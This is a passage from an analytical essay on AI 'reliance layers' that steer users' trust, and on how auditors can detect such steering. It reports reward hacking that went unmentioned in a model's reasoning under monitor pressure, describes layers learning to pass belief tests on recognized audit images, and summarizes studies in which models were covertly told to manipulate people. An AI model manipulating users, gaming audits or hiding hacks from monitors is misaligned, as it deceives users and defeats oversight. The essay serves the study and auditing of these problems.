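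Suppose the vendor protects the screener's belief about the AI's advantage, with the honest display of 20 as the baseline. The time she spends reading any number is as bad for her as losing one right decision per 100 images. If the screen shows nothing, she keeps her own answers. The table shows right decisions per 100 images, minus one if she reads a number.

| What the layer displays | Actual result | Path-specific score |
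|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 70 |
| 20 | 69 | 69 |
| 40 | 79 | 69 |

The path-specific score removes the reward for displaying 40. But it assumes that the screener holds the belief she would have formed on seeing 20, even if she sees nothing. The layer therefore learns to display nothing, because that saves reading time, and her actual result falls to 60. If the vendor used "no recommendation" as the baseline, the layer would again learn to display nothing.

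A news feed can still please its users if its score excludes changes in their opinions. But advice improves decisions mostly by changing what people believe, so a reliance layer scored this way would have little left to optimize. The vendor would have to choose what to recommend in another way, for example by training the layer to predict whether the user or the AI is right. The vendor could then use reactions to choose a layout that people read quickly, which would be useful because displayed recommendations slowed people down in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment.

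Alternatively, the vendor could protect only the screener's general trust in the AI, which she carries from one image to the next. The layer could still earn credit for changing her belief about the image in front of her. This would have removed the simulated robot's reward for lowering people's trust to make them more predictable, but the layer would still display 40 if that improved the current decision.

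*MONA* (2025) also removes the reward for influence that brings later benefits, by limiting what each action is credited for. It proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the immediate state, its reward and an approval score. If a screener gave the approval, the layer could therefore still gain by influencing her opinion of its advice.

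*The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests a more precise division. In its example, a person observes an AI agent's actions and can veto them. The agent can avoid a veto by behaving well or by interfering with what the person sees. The usual test finds a control incentive over the person's observations in both cases, so it can't distinguish earned trust from manipulation. A path-specific objective could exclude only the interference. For a reliance layer, this would mean crediting trust that comes from accurate recommendations but not trust that comes from persuasive wording. The vendor would then have to work out how much each contributed to trust.

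### When influence without an incentive does harm

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the site, since a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. The selection process again replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, but it ranked all the recommenders as if users' interests had followed a baseline.

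All three kinds of baseline slowed the change in interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more computing time. But users' interests still changed, even when the site recommended articles at random, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often, which speeds up the change. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy of moving recommenders between environments failed partly for this reason. It slowed learning at first but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then changed more.

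Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its remaining influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions.

A screener's view of the AI is probably less stable, because she may have few other sources of information about it. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people gave a lot of weight even to advice that appeared at random, and those who always saw the algorithm's estimate began to imitate it, although nobody had trained the system to cause either effect.

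A single harmful case proves that a belief is unstable, but to prove stability, the vendor would have to rule out harm from everything the layer might do for other reasons. This is impossible for a belief that deliberate influence can harm, because the layer could always do the same thing by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as a matter of degree, which designers have to assess from evidence.

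The danger is greatest when the highest-scoring action also changes the protected belief. In one of their examples, the posts a user finds most interesting would also radicalize them. A reliance layer scored on reading time could have the same problem. If "Follow the AI" is both the quickest wording to read and the most persuasive, the layer will learn to use it, even though the vendor has removed all credit for persuasion.

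### A score that experiments can't measure

A path-specific score depends on what a screener would do if she saw 40 but believed what she would have believed if she had seen 20. A vendor can show 20 to some screeners and 40 to others, but it can't observe the same person in both conditions at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify path-specific effects once they extend beyond a single time step.

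One event can affect the score both through the protected belief and in other ways. Suppose a recommendation leads the screener to refer a patient for tests. The referral adds to next week's workload, which the vendor wants to count, while the test results affect her trust in the AI, which the vendor wants to exclude. To compute the score, the vendor needs to know what would happen if her workload reflected the referral but her trust developed as if she had never referred the patient.

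Sometimes a vendor can separate such effects. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes counterfactual randomization, in which an experimenter sends a changed value to one part of a system while the other parts receive the original. If hospital software also used the recommendation to decide which images come first, the vendor could send 40 to the software and 20 to the screener. But the vendor can't use this method to separate the recommendation's effect on her reading speed from its effect on her beliefs, because both depend on the one number she sees.

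Otherwise the vendor has to add assumptions. If the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent of each other, a standard formula can separate direct effects from indirect ones (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, 2020). An assumption can also narrow the range of possible answers. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of assuming that exercise never causes diabetes in anyone. The vendor could similarly assume that a higher displayed advantage never makes anyone follow the AI less, but this would be wrong for contrary people.

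It may be impossible to test such an assumption with data. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out that even randomized experiments can't disprove many claims about what would have happened to a particular person, such as that Alice would have recovered if she had taken aspirin. It proposes that analysts choose these assumptions openly and keep them separate from what they can test. Two vendors with identical data could therefore compute different path-specific scores, and there might be no trial that could show which was right. Farquhar and colleagues could compute their scores because they used simulated users. A vendor with real users would also have to measure beliefs, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is hard.

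### Scoring only what nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid modeling beliefs altogether. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and their concern is that a very capable one might choose answers that manipulate its readers. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle earns nothing:

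reward = accuracy score if nobody reads the answer, otherwise 0

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains no reward by influencing readers. With a proper scoring rule, it does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

The outcome may be different when people read a prediction than when nobody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits rose when the public saw a prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

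A reliance layer would make the same kind of error if the vendor trained it to forecast the screener's final accuracy and scored it only on images where its recommendation was hidden. She works alone on those images and is right 60% of the time, so the layer learns to forecast 60%. On images where she sees an honest advantage of 20, she is right 70% of the time. This scoring removes the reward for influencing her, but only by excluding every reaction to a recommendation.

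The method works better for predicting who is right, since who is right about a single image doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the recommendation. Hiding recommendations would be most useful when people decide the correct answer. If a panel of doctors supplies the diagnosis used for scoring, the vendor can hide the recommendation from the panel and still show it to the screener. The panel also shouldn't see the screener's final answer, because the recommendation may have influenced it.

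Hiding recommendations from the screener has much larger drawbacks. The layer learns only from the cases where its recommendation is hidden, so if the vendor hides 5% of recommendations, it needs 7,400 images of a given type to collect 370 scored ones. If honest advice would have raised her accuracy from 60% to 70%, she also makes about 37 fewer right decisions on those 370 images. The vendor needs some unaided decisions anyway to check whether her skills are declining, so it could use these for both purposes.

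The scoring also needs an outcome that the vendor can verify. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment when the prediction is hidden. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. A vendor would make this mistake if it showed a backup system's recommendation whenever it hid the main system's.

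Each case also has to count separately. A recommendation the screener reads today can affect her skill on a hidden case next month, so a total over several months could reward influence again.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which people always read the system's answer, but the system chooses that answer using a model of the world in which it is sometimes hidden. Screeners therefore always get advice, but the model must correctly predict what they would do without it. If the vendor fitted the model only to records of screeners who had read recommendations, its predictions could include the influence the design is meant to exclude.

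## How can one tell whether the incentive is gone or hidden?

A vendor can adopt one of these designs in good faith and still leave an incentive in place, for instance by fitting a model to the wrong records. An outside auditor could look for that incentive with three tests. In the adaptation test, the auditor changes how simulated users react to advice, retrains the layer, and compares the new recommendations with the old ones. In the recomputation test, the auditor tries to reproduce the recommendations from the quantities the vendor disclosed. In the belief test, the auditor asks users to estimate their own accuracy and the AI's, then compares their estimates with the measured figures.

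The table shows how the tests apply to four layers, on images where the AI is right 80% of the time and the screeners 60%, so the AI's true advantage is 20 points. The screeners believe the displayed number.

| Layer | Display with ordinary users → with skeptical users | Does the disclosed rule reproduce the display? | Advantage screeners believe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the AI's advantage | 20 → 20 | Yes | 20 |
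| Maximizes final accuracy | 40 → 60 | No | 40 |
| Doubles the advantage, up to 40, by a published rule that the vendor picked for final accuracy | 40 → 40 | Yes | 40 |
| Displays the true advantage, with "follow the AI" already ticked because that raised final accuracy | 20 → 20 | Yes | 20 |

The last layer passes all three tests, even though the vendor chose the ticked box for its effect on people.

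### The adaptation test

This test uses Kenton and colleagues' idea that influence is goal-directed if the system would adapt when its actions had different effects. The auditor keeps the AI's answers, the screeners' first answers and the correct answers the same, and changes only the simulated reactions, so that the screeners' probability of following the AI is the displayed advantage divided by 60 instead of 40. A layer trained on final accuracy then raises the advantage it displays from 40 to 60. A layer trained to predict who is right never uses the reactions, so its training data are the same in both runs. With the same random settings, the two versions of this layer should be identical, and any difference means that reaction data have leaked in.

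The auditor has to retrain the layer, because a frozen one displays 40 to everyone. The auditor also has to rerun any other process the vendor uses to choose a version, such as A/B tests. If the vendor's designers remember what worked on earlier users, the auditor cannot rerun their decisions.

The choice of simulated users matters too, because Kenton and colleagues' method needs a change that alters the system's best policy. The doubling rule in the table is the best of the vendor's 20 rules for both ordinary and skeptical screeners, so repeating the selection with skeptics would not show whether the choice of rule depends on users' reactions. Suppose instead that the simulated screeners compare the displayed advantage with the AI's honest 80%. An advantage of more than 30 points would imply that they do worse alone than a coin toss, so they ignore it and keep their own answers. The best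 rule for these users multiplies the advantage by 1.5 and displays 30 points. The selection would now pick that rule, which shows the dependence. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of users, including some who penalize overstatement.

Tied scores complicate the audit in practice. Ordinary screeners follow the AI in every disagreement whether they see 40, 50 or 60, so all three displays get the same score. Two training runs with the same users could therefore end at different numbers by chance. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent always makes the same choice among equally good policies. Real training doesn't guarantee this, so the auditor would have to train several layers for each group of users and compare the ranges of numbers they produce.

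A changed recommendation isn't proof of steering. Suppose the vendor mistakenly estimates the screener's skill from her final answers instead of her first ones. If she follows the AI in half of their disagreements, her final accuracy is 70%, and the layer displays an advantage of 10. If she follows it in a quarter, her final accuracy is 65%, and the layer displays 15. The display depends on her reactions, but the layer gains nothing by influencing them. Kenton and colleagues check for such cases by cutting off the effects of the system's output and seeing whether it still adapts. To apply this check, the auditor would hide the recommendations from the simulated users and retrain. The layer with faulty records would still move from 10 to 15 when users followed the AI less often. An accuracy-trained layer could no longer affect its score, so training would no longer favor 60 over 40.

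Some layers adapt in order to influence people but do no harm. Giacchetta and colleagues' policy for showing or hiding the AI's prediction would fail the adaptation test, although it can't overstate anything. A failed test is a reason to find out how the layer uses information about people's reactions.

### The recomputation test

Recomputation is the easiest of the three tests to run because it requires no retraining and no participants. An auditor can apply it to every recommendation a layer has issued. The layer fails the test if, for example, the records show the AI ahead by 20 points on a type of image but the screen showed 40.

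Reproducing the recommendations from the disclosed rule can't detect steering built into the rule itself, such as a convenient way of grouping images. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the screener by 20 percentage points on 300 sharp images and less accurate by 20 points on 100 blurry ones. If the vendor treats all 400 as one type, the AI is ahead by 10 points on average, and the rule recommends following it everywhere. If the vendor treats them as two types, the rule recommends that the screener use her own judgment on the blurry ones. A vendor could try both groupings on users and keep the first because people follow the AI more often with it. Every recommendation would still be reproducible, but a screener who followed them all would make 20 fewer correct decisions on the blurry images than she would have made on her own. To catch this, the auditor needs to see which versions the vendor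 rejected and why.

An auditor also learns little by recomputing a trained network's output, because the result will match however the vendor trained the network. The auditor can instead compare the network's displays with outcomes. In the screener example, about 150 images with known answers are enough to estimate the AI's advantage to within 10 points, which distinguishes a 20-point advantage from a 40-point one. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 15,000 images, so a small exaggeration could go undetected for a long time. Comparing averages would also miss pooling, since a layer that shows 11 for every image in an equal mixture of 20-point and 2-point images is correct on average.

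### The belief test

For the belief test, the auditor asks the screener how many of 100 such images she would get right alone and how many the AI would. Suppose she first answers 70 for herself and 65 for the AI, which puts her 5 points ahead. After using the layer, she answers again. A control group sees the same confidence reports without the layer, because working with the AI can itself change people's views.

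Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, offer a way to score such answers. They had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response. A belief switch means that the person changed sides. A belief shift measures how far the person moved toward the AI's position:

belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

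Here a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. In 28.7% of responses, participants kept their position and became more certain of it, a change that would not appear in a record of their decisions. The screener switches sides whether she ends up believing the AI has a 20-point or a 40-point advantage. Only the size of the shift in her belief distinguishes the two layers, at 25 points for the honest one and 45 for the one that overstates.

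People can also misread what a system tells them. Wu and colleagues found that participants' beliefs seemed to move against the AI in 19.3% of responses. The figure fell to 12.2% when they used the side participants thought the AI had taken. An auditor should therefore ask screeners what they think a recommendation means. Someone who reads "AI better by 40 points" as "the AI is right 40% of the time" will give answers that look like distrust.

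Two large studies from 2026 suggest that scanning recommendations for manipulative language wouldn't work, though it would be easier than questioning users. In one of them, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six versions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or well-meant. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

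The researchers then applied several published methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and that correlation was weak (0.137). Scores for manipulative tactics had correlations close to zero. These methods may still detect tactics well, since a conversation can contain manipulative language without changing the listener's beliefs.

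Language models that predicted the belief change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But the best model was off by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for always predicting no change. This is also a problem for the adaptation test, because an auditor who uses a language model as a simulated user can't be sure real users would react the same way. Participants gave their ratings immediately after the conversation, so the study didn't measure whether the changes lasted.

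Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured tactics and effects separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided cards. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to promote one side. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, and in another, they told it not to deceive anyone. Afterward, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their payment.

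The researchers counted tactics only in the policy experiments, where the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The investment results were similar, except that the manipulative version more often strengthened existing views. On supplements, the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the cards or the version without manipulation instructions, and the latter strengthened existing views less often than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and disparaging opponents with more, but these are only correlations.

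A reliance layer can shift users' beliefs even when its wording is unobjectionable, so an auditor has to question users to detect the shift. These should be the people who will actually use the layer, since results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read one-sided cards, so their figures measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided text, not the model's total influence. An auditor of a reliance layer has a better standard of comparison, because the AI's advantage has a correct value and an opinion on a policy does not. The auditor can therefore tell whether a belief became more accurate or merely changed.

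The belief test can still miss an incentive. Suppose screeners have learned to halve any advantage they see, and follow the AI only if they then believe it is at least 20 points ahead. On images where the true advantage is 20, a layer trained on final accuracy will display 40, the screeners will believe 20, and the test will detect no error. But the layer will also display 40 on images where the true advantage is 2, and the screeners will again believe 20. The auditor should therefore include images with different true advantages. No choice of images helps if the layer works through a ticked box or through fear of being blamed for overruling the AI, because the screeners' beliefs may then be accurate.

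### When the vendor trains on the test

A test can lose its value once passing it becomes part of the training score. Suppose the auditor asks about every 50th image, and the vendor penalizes the layer for each wrong belief. If the layer can recognize those images, it will learn to display 20 on them and 40 on the others. It will then pass the belief test perfectly, and final accuracy will drop only from 80% to 79.8%.

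Google observed a case of this kind in a language model. During training, such models sometimes get a high score by using a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models produce written reasoning before they answer, and this text often mentions the shortcut, so developers monitor it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, hacking was mentioned about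 as often at the end as at the start.

Anyone counting only the mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. One small run can't show how often this happens, but the comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it does use what they find to make its training environments harder to exploit. A vendor could treat an audit the same way. If the audit finds that screeners believe in a 40-point advantage, the vendor should replace the score that rewards the overstatement rather than add a penalty for failing the belief test.

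If a vendor submits one version after another until one passes, it is using the test to select a version, even if the test is kept out of the training score. The auditor should therefore use new images and new participants each time and publish the failures along with the pass.

Recomputation is less vulnerable to gaming, because a vendor that trains the displayed number to match the true advantage on every image is doing what the auditor wants. But the test covers only the number, so pressure on it could move the steering into the wording or the ticked box. Filtering out lies had a similar effect on Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, whose influence moved into its advice.

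### Is relocation a gain in itself?

A defender of separation can concede that the reliance layer still steers people but argue that it is a better place for the steering. When the vendor alters the confidence report, the screener sees 92% and nothing on the screen contradicts it. With separation, she sees an honest 80% beside "AI better by 40 points". If she subtracts, she finds that the recommendation implies she is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The honest figure therefore limits the advantage the vendor can plausibly claim to 30 points, whereas a displayed 92% would have allowed 42. She would still need to know her own accuracy to work out that the true advantage is 20 points.

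Separation also makes the steering easier to measure. A hospital can switch the layer off on a random sample of images and display the true advantage on another. In the running example, the hospital would find that half of the layer's benefit comes from the overstatement. If the hospital doesn't want that half, it can replace the layer with a fixed rule and leave the diagnostic model alone. It can also keep using the confidence reports for other purposes, such as detecting that the AI has become less accurate. All of this works only if the vendor trained the two parts separately, as Noti and Chen did. If both were trained on one score, the confidence reports would still be adjusted to work with the layer after it was switched off.

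For the screener herself, the gain depends on whether she and her colleagues look at the honest figure. Suppose a share s of them do the subtraction and ignore any advantage above 30 points, while the rest take the recommendation at face value. If the layer displays 30, everyone follows the AI in three-quarters of disagreements and is right 75% of the time. If it displays 40, those who check are right 60% of the time and the others 80%, for an average of

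80% − 20 points × s

This is higher than 75% when s is below one quarter. If fewer than a quarter of the screeners check, a layer trained on final accuracy will display 40, and those who check won't benefit from it. If more than a quarter check, it will display 30, which reduces the overstatement for everyone, including colleagues who never look at the figure.

It is unclear which side of that line real users would fall on. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment, only about a quarter of participants noticed that the AI's stated confidence was too high, although they had no honest figure to compare it with. A layer that models each user separately could also avoid the problem by showing 30 to the screeners who check and 40 to the others, so that the careful users would no longer protect anyone else.

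An auditor can test whether the honest confidence report works as a check by comparing cases with the same recommendation but different reported confidence, say 60% and 95%. If screeners follow "AI better by 40 points" equally often in both, they are ignoring the report. The auditor and the hospital would still benefit from keeping the recommendation separate from the report, but the screeners would be no better protected than when the report was altered.
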